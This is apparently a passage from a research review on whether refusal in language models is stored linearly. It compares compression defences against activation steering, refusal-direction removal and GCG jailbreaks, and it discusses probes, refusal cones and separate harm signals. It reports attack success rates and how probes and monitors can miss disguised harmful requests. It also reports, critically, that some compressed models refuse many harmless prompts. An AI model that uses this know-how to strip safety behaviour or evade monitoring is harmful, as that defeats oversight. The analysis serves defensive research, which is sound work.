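| Llama 2 7B | Original | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | Fine-tuned, FJLT settings | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| | FJLT | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| | Fine-tuned, bottleneck settings | not reported | 0.55 | not reported | 0.99 |
| | Bottleneck | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
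| Gemma 1.1 7B | Original | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| | Fine-tuned, FJLT settings | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| | FJLT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| | Fine-tuned, bottleneck settings | not reported | 0.00 | not reported | 0.75 |
| | Bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2 7B | Original | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| | Fine-tuned, FJLT settings | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| | FJLT | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
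| | Fine-tuned, bottleneck settings | not reported | 0.08 | not reported | 0.98 |
| | Bottleneck | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

On Llama 2, plain fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement on harmful prompts. It raised the steered refusal score from 0.03 to 0.66, and FJLT added another 0.28. The plain fine-tuning score varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.17. On Gemma and Qwen, plain fine-tuning gave no protection, so the gains there came from compression. FJLT scored 0.53 higher than plain fine-tuning on Gemma and 0.75 higher on Qwen. The bottleneck did well on Gemma but reached only 0.23 on Qwen, where steering still overcame it on most prompts.

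These scores mean much more if the researchers computed a new vector for each compressed model. Fine-tuning can move a direction, so a vector from the original model could fail on the compressed model even if an equally effective one exists there. The researchers don't explicitly say that they recomputed the vectors, but the paper's wording suggests they did. They describe "attacking each model" in the captions, and the appendix's check for lost safety training makes sense only if they searched each model separately.

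The results on harmless prompts are harder to reconcile with the claim that these models lack a linear safety direction. Steering raised refusals of these prompts by at least 30 percentage points in all six compressed models, and from 12% to 76% in the FJLT version of Qwen. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in ordinary models that could both induce and suppress refusal, and these results show at least the first effect. Some of the increase could come from disturbing the activations in any direction, and the tables don't include a random vector of the same length as a control. Without that control, the more natural reading is that the vector can still make these models refuse but can no longer stop them from refusing.

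A stronger tendency to refuse could produce the same asymmetry even if the representation is perfectly linear. If a compressed model favours refusal by a wide margin on harmful prompts, a vector of fixed length may be too short to reverse this. The FJLT models' training data would encourage such a margin, since every example ends in a refusal. But the Gemma and Qwen controls were trained on similar data and did not resist steering, so the data can't be the only cause. Testing the same vector at several lengths would help distinguish a wide margin from a missing direction.

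Removing the direction from every layer partly tests whether the protection comes only from shorter vectors, because removal does not depend on the vector's length. Under this attack, Llama 2's refusal score was 0.07 for the original model, 0.47 after plain fine-tuning, 0.96 with FJLT and 0.97 with the bottleneck. Qwen's bottleneck version did better than it had under addition, scoring 0.65 against 0.48 for plain fine-tuning. Shorter vectors therefore don't fully explain the protection. It also carried over to AdvBench and HarmBench, two other sets of harmful prompts, where both compressed versions of Llama 2 refused at least 93% of prompts under either attack.

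Refusal scores can overstate safety, though. When the researchers removed the direction from Gemma's bottleneck version on AdvBench, 73% of its replies contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard 2 judged only 24% safe. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, at least 49% of the replies contained a refusal phrase but were judged unsafe. The gap was smaller for the Llama 2 control with the bottleneck settings, which had a refusal score of 0.55 and a safety score of 0.35.

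### The choice of head and layer

Teo and colleagues varied the position of the compression while holding its size constant, and found that position greatly affected the protection. This is evidence against the explanation that having fewer dimensions makes safety non-linear, because the protection would then depend mainly on how much a method compresses.

They applied the FJLT to eight different heads of Llama 2, one at a time. Under vector addition, refusal scores on harmful prompts ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. Only heads 0 and 20 clearly exceeded plain fine-tuning, while the other six scored within one standard deviation of it. With head 20, steering also made the model refuse 94% of harmless prompts. The main results use head 0, the best of the eight. Because this comparison used the same test prompts as the main results, the score of 0.94 may be slightly too high, although similar scores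 on AdvBench and HarmBench suggest the bias is small.

Projecting more heads did not solve the problem. With eight heads, refusal of harmful prompts rose to between 0.88 and 0.99, but steered refusal of harmless prompts was at least 0.83. The replies also became less fluent. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, reached 12.61 in one case, compared with 1.37 for head 0 alone. The researchers concluded that such a model may refuse everything and overfit its training data.

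The bottleneck's position had an even clearer effect:

| Bottleneck after layer | Harmful refused, steered | Harmless refused, steered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first layer) | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 31 (the last layer) | 0.45 | 0.97 |

Every row has K = 2,048, yet from layer 25 onwards the bottleneck scores about the same as plain fine-tuning (0.55). Teo and colleagues suggest that late activations contain more complex information, so compressing them loses more, while an early bottleneck leaves many layers in which the model can adapt. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns retraining. An early bottleneck changes the input to almost the whole network, so fine-tuning has to rework almost every later layer. The protection may come from that reworking and have little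 to do with the number of dimensions.

Qwen's FJLT version provides similar evidence. Only its last eight layers contain the projection, so all earlier layers compute their activations without compression. Its steered refusal score still rose to 0.89. Perhaps the late layers learned to produce refusals in a way that no longer depends on the vector, while the earlier layers still represent harm much as before. Probes on the earlier layers could test this.

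### Lower probe accuracy

The direct evidence for a change in representation comes from linear probes for harmfulness. Teo and colleagues found that the probes were less accurate on both compressed versions of Llama 2 and Gemma than on the originals, with a smaller drop for Qwen. Their bar chart doesn't give exact figures or include the plain fine-tuned models, so part of the drop may come from fine-tuning rather than compression. They also had to add a third component to their Gemma plots before the original model's two classes looked separable.

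The probe results do not match the steering results well. Qwen's probe accuracy fell only slightly, yet its FJLT version resisted steering almost as well as Llama 2's. If losing linear structure caused the protection, Qwen should have been the easiest to steer, because it kept most of its linear structure. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Qwen's results count against the proposed mechanism.

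Reducing separability may also carry a risk beyond making harm harder for a monitor to detect. Models that consistently refuse harmful requests in widely used languages often fail to do so in languages with little training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* attributes this failure to harmful and harmless prompts lying too close together, finding much weaker separation in those languages than in English. The paper treats greater separability as a goal of safety training. The compressed models show that good refusal can coexist with lower probe accuracy on English test sets. Before anyone adopts compression as a defence, it is worth checking whether this also holds in languages where separation was weak to begin with.

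### Costs on harmless requests and other tasks

The most immediate drawback of FJLT is over-refusal. Without steering, the FJLT version of Llama 2 refused 28% of harmless prompts, compared with none for the original and 4% after plain fine-tuning. Gemma's FJLT version refused 25%. Teo and colleagues describe these rates as comparable to the originals, which understates the increase. An assistant that refuses a quarter of ordinary requests would be hard to use. The bottleneck version of Llama 2 refused none.

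FJLT did even more damage to other abilities. GSM8k is a set of simple mathematical word problems, and these are the percentages that each version answered correctly:

| Model | Original | Plain fine-tuning | FJLT | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.26 | 22.06 | 1.90 | 21.08 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 50.64 | 39.80 | 14.78 | 45.41 |
| Qwen2 7B | 82.03 | 81.50 | 27.67 | 27.82 |

Llama 2's FJLT version also became much worse at summarising conversations. Its score for word overlap with reference summaries fell from 23.89 to 7.35. The plain fine-tuned model was trained with the same settings and scored 21.28, so the settings alone can't have caused the drop.

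The researchers attribute the damage to information loss that accumulates across layers. The random projection is indeed imprecise at this size. When a query and a key are perpendicular, their dot product should be zero, but after projection to 64 numbers it is typically off by about an eighth of the product of their lengths. The exponential used to convert dot products into attention weights can magnify such errors. The training data may also contribute, because refusals give a model little practice at summarising or arithmetic with its altered head. Adding the bottleneck's harmless examples to FJLT training would show how much of the ability can be recovered.

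These losses affect the scientific claim as well as the practical one. A model that gets 98% of simple arithmetic problems wrong and refuses many harmless prompts is weak evidence that a normally useful model can store safety non-linearly. The bottleneck versions of Llama 2 and Gemma are better evidence, since they resisted steering and kept most of their GSM8k accuracy. Qwen's bottleneck version lost two thirds of its accuracy and gained little protection.

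### Attacks through the prompt

Teo and colleagues also tested Llama 2 with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated search for prompts that make a model comply, without editing its activations. GCG succeeded on 42% of attempts against the original model, 53% against the FJLT version and 43% against the bottleneck version. The paper does not report the number of prompts or a result for plain fine-tuning. If there were 100 prompts per model, as in the main tests, the 11-point gap between the original and FJLT versions could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that FJLT makes the model more vulnerable. Neither method shows any sign of protecting against GCG. The researchers accept this and recommend combining compression with other defences.

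This result means compression could be useful mainly against attackers who have the weights and steer the model but do not retrain it. Against people who can send only text, the bottleneck left Llama 2 about as vulnerable to GCG as before. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model instead of steering it, and the training runs in this paper took between 4 and 30 minutes on four high-end graphics processors.

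## Plots and probes that suggest safety is not linear

Teo and colleagues support their claim about the compressed models partly with plots in which harmful and harmless prompts mix. But the prompts also seemed to separate poorly in two uncompressed models, Gemma 1.1 7B and Qwen2 0.5B, yet linear steering worked on both. Another group has argued from plots of six models that refusal is non-linear in general. Whether such plots can predict steering outcomes depends on which features of the activations they preserve.

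### Gemma's third component

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of greatest variation without using the labels "harmful" and "harmless". In a plot of the top two components for the unmodified Gemma, harmful and harmless prompts overlapped, even though the model reliably refuses harmful ones. Teo and colleagues recognised that this seemed to contradict their theory, which predicts a linear representation in such a model. When they added the third component, a flat plane separated the two classes, so the apparent non-linearity came from plotting only two components.

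For example, suppose half the prompts are harmful, the averages of the harmful and harmless classes lie 4 units apart along one direction, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 around its average. The variance along this direction is then 1² + 2² = 5. If differences in topic produce a variance of 9 along a second direction, and differences in length a variance of 6 along a third, topic and length become the top two components. A plot of those two components won't show the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, even though a linear probe with a flat boundary halfway between the class averages would misclassify only 2.3% of prompts.

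Real activations vary along more than enough dimensions for this to happen. When Saglam and colleagues ran science abstracts through their models, fewer than 10% of the components often accounted for nearly all the variance, but even 5% of Gemma's 3,072 dimensions is more than 150 components.

Steering confirmed that Gemma had a usable direction. Vector addition more than halved its refusal score on harmful prompts, and removing the direction lowered the score to 0.14. A prediction of resistance based on the two-component plot would therefore have been wrong.

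The compressed versions of Gemma still looked mixed with three components, and Teo and colleagues took this to confirm their hypothesis. But adding one component had reversed the conclusion for the original model, and fine-tuning may have moved the distinction to a component beyond the third. Their linear probes are better evidence because a probe can use every dimension.

### Weak separation and easy steering in Qwen2 0.5B

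Teo and colleagues chose Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a model with 896 dimensions, to test whether compression still helps when the linear structure is weak to begin with. Its harmful and harmless prompts separate less clearly than those of Llama 2. Under vector addition, the unmodified model refused only 1% of harmful prompts, fewer than any of the three larger models. Poor separation therefore does not seem to have protected it against steering.

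The paper gives no refusal score for this model without steering, so the size of the drop is unknown, and a small model may have refused less to start with. Still, a score of 0.01 shows almost no resistance to steering, and under steering the model also refused 91% of harmless prompts. Llama Guard 2 judged 27% of its replies to harmful prompts safe, though almost none contained a refusal phrase, perhaps because a model this small often answers badly.

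Steering can work even when individual prompts from the two classes overlap, because the steering vector comes from averages. Suppose the averages lie 4 units apart but each class scatters by 4 units along the line between them. A flat boundary on that line misclassifies 31% of prompts, even though the averages are as far apart as in the earlier example. The separation may also be weak at the last layer, which Teo and colleagues normally plot, and stronger at the layer the vector was taken from.

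### The correlation between separation and steering

Teo and colleagues could reply that one exception does not refute a general tendency, and other researchers have found such a tendency. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to compute vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Where steering worked well, activations for the two kinds of answer formed tight groups along the line between their averages, and where it worked badly, they overlapped. Steering shifted the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the same relationship between separation and steering.

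The broadest test comes from Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, who used six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (squared length of the difference in means) / (total variance of class 1 + total variance of class 2)

Steerability here is measured as the rate at which a model's preference for the intended answer grows with the length of the added vector. The correlation between the two was 0.76, and still 0.74 after adjusting for differences between datasets. The adjustment matters because Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 2 are different models tested on the same behaviour.

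This makes the reply reasonable. But a correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability, so exceptions should be common. Bhattarai and Alhanai also warn that they did not test whether separation causes steerability and studied only one way of computing vectors.

Their explanation for the correlation weakens the reply further. They generated artificial activations around a known direction and checked how closely the difference-in-means vector matched it. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the match. Poor separation may therefore mean only that the average of a limited sample gives a poor estimate of the direction. In the example with a scatter of 4 units, suppose the scatter is equally large in all 896 dimensions. A vector computed from 128 prompts per class would then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.26 with the true direction. With 12,800 prompts per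 class, the similarity would rise to about 0.94. A model like this would appear to resist steering in a small test, while a larger test would find the direction. (Qwen2 0.5B's activations are presumably less evenly scattered, since steering it was easy.)

### Six models and three plotting methods

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) made a more general case for non-linearity in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*. They studied two small models each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families, with residual streams of 896 to 3,072 dimensions. They ran harmful prompts from an adversarial test set and harmless ones from Alpaca through each model, and recorded the residual stream at the last token after every attention component and MLP. They then plotted these activations using PCA and two non-linear dimensionality-reduction methods, t-SNE (t-distributed Stochastic Neighbor Embedding)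 and UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection).

They scored the plots with the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV). It first rescales every axis to a standard deviation of one half. For two classes and D axes, the score is then:

GDV = (average distance within a class − average distance between classes) / √D

Complete overlap gives 0, and two tight, widely separated clusters give −1. These are the best scores for each model, with the layer where they occurred:

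| Model | Layers | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | −0.45 (layer 12) | −0.62 (layer 9) | −0.69 (layer 16) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | −0.51 (layer 24) | −0.60 (layer 11) | −0.80 (layer 15) |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 24 | −0.46 (layer 1) | −0.73 (layer 5) | −0.87 (layer 5) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 28 | −0.44 (layer 4) | −0.71 (layer 2) | −0.89 (layer 18) |
| Bloom 560M | 24 | −0.41 (layer 5) | −0.60 (layer 23) | −0.65 (layer 22) |
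| Bloom 3B | 30 | −0.40 (layer 6) | −0.63 (layer 28) | −0.66 (layer 25) |

Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that all six models distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, but at depths that differ by family: Qwen2 in the early layers, Bloom around the fifth and sixth, and Llama gradually towards the end. Because t-SNE and UMAP scored better than PCA in every model, they call refusal "inherently nonlinear and multidimensional". They also saw the harmful prompts split into smaller groups at layer 11 of Qwen2 1.5B, which they read as a sign of finer distinctions among kinds of harm.

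The differences between families hold only for the PCA plots. In Bloom 3B, separation is best at layer 6 with PCA, layer 25 with UMAP and layer 28 with t-SNE. Qwen2's early peak may also have little to do with harm. At layer 1 the model has barely begun to combine words, so the plot probably reflects differences in wording between the two prompt collections. The researchers grouped prompts by collection, not by whether the model refused them, so even a perfect score would not describe refusal directly.

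Their data also include Qwen2 0.5B, the model that Teo and colleagues describe as weakly separated. In the PCA plots, it scored −0.46, about the same as Llama 3.2 1B, which has more than twice as many dimensions. Qwen2's separation is therefore not weak at every layer, which may be part of why steering worked.

The conclusion about non-linearity depends on the GDV, which rewards compact clusters and does not test for a flat boundary, so it cannot show on its own whether a representation is linear. If all harmful prompts in a two-axis plot had one horizontal position and all harmless ones another, and both classes spread vertically in the same bell curve, a straight line would separate them perfectly, but the GDV would be only about −0.45. The PCA scores in the table range from −0.40 to −0.51, so they are compatible with an almost perfect linear boundary. In contrast, four tight clusters in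 the XOR pattern score about −0.21, although no straight line separates the classes.

### What the plots preserve

PCA keeps each activation's position along the chosen components and discards the rest, so no two points look further apart than they are. A gap between classes in a PCA plot is therefore real, but classes that overlap in the plot may still be separate in the full activation space, as they were for Gemma.

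t-SNE works differently. It converts the distances between activations into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then moves points around the page until their positions give similar probabilities. This preserves local neighbourhoods. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that the method recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data, so a t-SNE plot can be a good way to find groups that really exist.

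A t-SNE plot is a poor way to judge how distinct groups are. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a plot does not always reveal how strongly the original data cluster. In one of its examples, the plot shows two clear clusters although the original points are all nearly the same distance apart. The paper also proves that t-SNE cannot show one point as far away from all the others, whatever the data. This limitation matters for safety because an unusual harmful prompt that lies far from the rest may be the one a defence misses.

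UMAP links each activation to its neighbours in a graph and arranges that graph on the page. Hildebrandt and colleagues prefer it because it is designed to preserve the overall arrangement as well as local neighbourhoods. The proofs about t-SNE do not cover UMAP, but UMAP also positions points by optimisation, so the plot can show a straight line in activation space as a curve, or a curve as a straight line.

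This affects the comparison in the table. Both methods pull neighbours together, which shrinks the distances within a class and so improves the GDV. Choosing the best plot from every layer may help them further if their scores vary more than PCA's. UMAP would probably score better than PCA even on many sets of activations that a flat boundary divides perfectly.

Even if a curve in the plot did reflect a real curve in the activations, the model might use only a linear feature of it. Imagine activations spread along the upper half of a circle, with harmful prompts on the right and harmless ones on the left. A vertical line through the centre divides the classes, so later layers could use the horizontal position alone to determine whether the model refuses. Steering experiments could have tested this, but Hildebrandt and colleagues report none, although they computed difference-in-means vectors.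 Their plots therefore do not contradict the finding of Arditi and colleagues that one direction controls refusal.

### Evidence for flat boundaries

Saglam and colleagues looked for flat boundaries in the full space. They tested all eleven of their models on scientific abstracts from six subjects, comparing the subjects in 15 pairs. In the best layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3, a flat boundary separated every pair without error. In the smallest GPT-2, no flat boundary separated a pair perfectly, but the average accuracy was 96.68%. GPT-2's subjects are not linearly separable by the strict definition, but it would be a mistake to call their representation non-linear when a flat boundary sorts nearly all the abstracts correctly. The same caution applies to prompts about harm.

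The safety part of the study covered only chat models. It used WildJailbreak, a dataset with about 50,000 direct harmful prompts, 50,000 direct harmless ones, and more than 160,000 adversarial prompts, which wrap a harmful or harmless request in a misleading story or hypothetical. At the last layer, the direct harmful, direct harmless and adversarial prompts formed separate groups, and the researchers describe the boundaries between them as linear. The separation of the 100,000 direct prompts can't be trivial, because a flat boundary in about 4,000 dimensions would be unlikely to separate more than about 8,000 randomly labelled points.

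The data are also harder than those of Hildebrandt and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote the direct harmless prompts to resemble unsafe ones in keywords or topic, so a few alarming words are less likely to explain the result. But length could still explain much of the gap between direct and adversarial prompts, since the direct ones average 15 to 19 tokens and the adversarial ones 155 to 186.

The last-layer activations for harmful and harmless adversarial prompts overlapped. When Saglam and colleagues trained a six-layer neural network on these activations, it classified all 2,000 direct test prompts correctly. Among the adversarial prompts, it mistook 55 of 210 harmless ones for harmful and 163 of 2,000 harmful ones for harmless. These errors suggest that the last layer contains less usable information about harm when the request is disguised. They are not simply due to the limits of a linear classifier,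 because this network can draw curved boundaries.

These results are compatible with the UMAP plots, because activations can form tight clusters with a flat boundary between them. The study gives good evidence that chat models can represent plainly harmful and harmless prompts linearly at the last layer. Linear structure is most likely there, because the output layer that follows is linear. The study doesn't establish whether the middle layers also represent these prompts linearly.

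### What a probe can establish

If a linear probe classifies new prompts accurately, some distinction between them is linearly readable at that layer and token, but it may not be harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes trained to detect malicious prompts. Their accuracy was above 98% on data like their training set but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns.

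Poor probe performance is harder to interpret. If a linear probe fails but a non-linear one succeeds on the same new prompts, the information is present at that point in a non-linear form. If both fail, the information may be missing there, or the probes may have had too few training examples. Teo and colleagues trained only linear probes, so the drop in accuracy after compression could mean the last-layer activations hold less information about harm at the end of the prompt. The models could still retrieve that information while writing the reply.

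Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Saglam and colleagues found that adding one sentence that asks for step-by-step reasoning moves a question's activation across a flat boundary. When they added the difference between the average activations with and without that sentence to the model's activations, the models often reasoned step by step without the instruction. In preliminary experiments, described only briefly, they did the same with the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and the models responded to malicious requests with gibberish. The classes were clearly separated in both cases, but only the reasoning vector produced the intended behaviour.

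## Refusal controlled by several directions or a curved feature

Researchers can search for steering vectors by their effect on the model's replies instead of averaging activations. In ordinary chat models, such searches have found many vectors that control refusal, including some perpendicular to the difference in means. So if the difference-in-means vector doesn't change a model's refusals, other vectors still might, or the model may rely on a curved feature that no single vector captures.

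### Concept cones

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) searches for directions that control refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The method starts from a random vector and adjusts it in small steps to meet set criteria. Adding more of the vector should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful prompts without changing its answers to harmless ones.

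The optimised vectors controlled refusal at least about as well as the difference in means, and they did less damage. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4. The researchers also report that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most difference-in-means candidates had side effects too severe for them to count as successes. Teo and colleagues considered only difference-in-means candidates when they attacked their compressed models.

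One optimised vector still fits the picture of a single refusal direction, so Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of them. They take N perpendicular vectors of length one, b₁ to b_N, and consider every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

This region is called a concept cone if every direction in it controls refusal. With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three, it is shaped like the corner of a room. The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting one refusal vector from another could cancel the effect.

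The researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model, but the larger cones contained more directions that had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped clearly beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider (5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model), though the 14B model also has about nine times as many parameters. If width is the reason, an attacker would have fewer directions to use in a narrower model, which is a better argument for compression than the bound on random labels.

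A model can have a refusal cone even if refusal has only one mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation (x₁, x₂) satisfies x₁ + x₂ > 4, and that harmful prompts produce the activation (3, 3) and harmless ones (0, 0). Removing the direction (1, 0) from a harmful activation leaves (0, 3), so the model answers. Removing (0, 1), or any direction between the two, has the same effect. Adding a vector of length 5 in any of these directions to a harmless activation raises the sum to at least 5, so the model refuses. The quarter-plane between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is therefore a two-dimensional refusal cone. But refusal depends only on the activation's component along (1, 1)/√2, and the other directions work because they have a positive component along it.

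This explanation also predicts that larger cones work less well. If N perpendicular basis vectors overlap equally with the one true direction, removing one of them takes away 1/N of the quantity that triggers refusal, which is half in two dimensions and a fifth in five. The measured decline fits this pattern, so evidence for a second mechanism has to come from directions that do not work through the first mechanism.

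### Perpendicular directions that interact

Wollschläger and colleagues next searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and found one. In the example above, the only direction perpendicular to (1, 1)/√2 is (1, −1)/√2, which has no effect on refusal, so the new direction looks like a second mechanism. But removing either direction also reduced the other in later layers' activations.

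This can happen because later layers mix components that earlier layers keep separate. Suppose a harmful prompt produces the activation (4, 2), and the next MLP adds half of the first entry to the second, giving (4, 4). If someone removes the direction (1, 0) before that step, the activation becomes (0, 2), and the MLP has nothing to add. The second entry ends at 2 instead of 4, although the removal did not change it directly.

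Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, found the same kind of interaction among representations of harm. They computed harm vectors for 11 risk categories from closely matched prompts, such as one about secretly growing cannabis indoors and another about growing tomatoes. They then subtracted each vector's component along a general harm direction, which left a residual perpendicular to general harm at that layer. Most of these residuals, when added to activations on harmless prompts, still moved later activations towards general harm, and did so more than random perpendicular vectors. Some residuals also made the models refuse harmless requests.

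Because perpendicular directions can interact in this way, Wollschläger and colleagues define a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x be the activation at some layer in a normal run, and let x′ be the activation there when someone removes the direction μ throughout the network. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x′, λ)

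and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. In words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the activations express the other.

The researchers added a penalty for violations of this condition and repeated the search. They found several refusal directions that were almost independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each had a larger effect than a random vector, though the effect shrank as the researchers added constraints. When they removed these directions together from Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew with each additional direction, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar increase. Some adversarial prompts also reduced the component along one independent direction, so that direction is not just an artefact of editing activations.

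This is the best evidence so far that refusal has more than one mechanism, but it does not show that the mechanisms are fully independent. The test compares two directions with each other at the last token of harmful prompts, so it would not detect whether both feed a third component that controls the reply. The search may also have made the directions more alike than necessary, because it optimised all of them for the same target replies.

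### One control for many kinds of refusal

A model with several refusal mechanisms might use different ones for different reasons to refuse. Joad and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some kinds concern safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others concern requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. In Gemma, most pairs of vectors had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular. The safety vectors were more similar to one another than to the rest.

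The researchers then steered each model along each vector, using 200 prompts on which the unaltered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, every vector raised refusal to between 92% and 100% on harmful prompts and between 93% and 100% on harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the vectors all adjust the same control. These figures are weak evidence for that, because any vector that makes a model refuse almost everything would produce them. A separate comparison at lower strengths supports the conclusion better, because the vectors followed a similar trade-off, although some non-safety vectors needed more strength.

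The vector for incomplete requests was an exception. In Llama it raised refusal to only 65% on harmful prompts and 70% on harmless ones, and in Qwen it barely changed either rate.

The wording of the refusals did differ. Vectors from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, vectors from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and vectors from safety prompts produced warnings about harm or illegality. A researcher who counts only refusals would miss these differences.

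Removing the vectors had less uniform effects. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that a model originally refused but stopped refusing after one vector was removed. The mixed vector comes from prompts of all 11 kinds.

| Model | Median of the 11 vectors | Most effective of the 11 | Mixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 6.5 | 73.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3 | 14.1 | 81.1 |

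A simple model can explain why the mixed vector has a much larger effect. Suppose each of the 11 vectors is the sum of a shared core and a part specific to its category, and that the core and the specific parts are all equally long and perpendicular to one another. Any two vectors then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. Removing one vector takes away only half of an activation's component along the core. Removing the average of all 11 takes away 92% of it, because the specific parts mostly cancel in the average.

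For a defender, this means a direction estimated from one kind of harmful prompt may capture the shared core poorly. However, the low figures for single vectors are hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. According to the text, removing a general safety vector made safety refusals collapse but left 30 to 50% of the refusals in the non-safety categories. In the table's test, the same vector affected only 1.8% of prompts in Gemma. The two tests use different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

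Joad and colleagues looked for the shared core with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Different kinds of refusal shared a small set of features, but each also had its own. Steering with the ten most relevant features raised refusal much as the original vectors had. The match was looser in Llama, where the features for requests for help with crimes made the model refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones, a different trade-off from the one the original vectors produced.

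Evidence from a different architecture also favours a shared control. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a refusal direction from a transformer still controlled refusal after a rotation mapped it into Mamba, which processes text without attention. A random direction perpendicular to the refusal direction had a far smaller effect.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

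All of these searches look for directions that change refusal, and some of those directions may work by changing the model's representation of harm. For example, adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction at the best layer made Llama 3 8B refuse 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction, although it was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. A model can therefore have two nearly perpendicular directions that both cause refusal, because refusal follows from harm recognition.

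Zhao and colleagues also report that harmfulness directions differ between risk categories while refusal directions are similar. This may still be compatible with the 11 distinct vectors that Joad and colleagues found, because Zhao and colleagues' categories all concern harm, while many of the differences between the 11 vectors are between safety refusals and other kinds.

The link between judging a request harmful and refusing it varies in strength. When Park and colleagues added the residual for hate and harassment in Qwen2.5 7B, the share of harmless requests that the model judged harmful rose by 60.6 percentage points, but the model refused only 1% of requests. Adding the residual for illegal activity raised that share by just 5.1 points, and the model refused 7.1% of requests. A vector can therefore change what a model judges to be harmful without much effect on what it refuses.

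*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) suggests that refusal may depend on one input and still involve many dimensions later. When the researchers replaced a growing number of dimensions of moral content in OLMo, an open model, the effect on moral judgement kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single dimension, the one for harm. At the point where the model commits to a reply, activations occupied 8 to 15 effective dimensions in all four architectures tested.

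The harm and refusal signals can also differ in timing. In six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that harm remained readable while the model reasoned, but the strong contributions to refusal came when it began its answer. *HARC* measured harm and refusal directions over the first 32 tokens of the reply and found that models often represented content as harmful while writing it, even when they had not represented the prompt that way. Of the three kinds of adversarial prompts it examined, one mainly reduced the refusal component, another mainly reduced the harm component, and the third reduced both. A defence that monitors only one of these components, and only at the end of the prompt, will miss some of these cases.

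### Dominant and minor safety directions

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for the directions that safety training itself creates. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse difficult adversarial prompts and compared its activations before and after. They fitted a matrix W and an offset b so that, for each original activation x, Wx + b was as close as possible to the new activation. They then split W − I, where I is the identity matrix, into perpendicular directions ranked by how much each contributed to the change.

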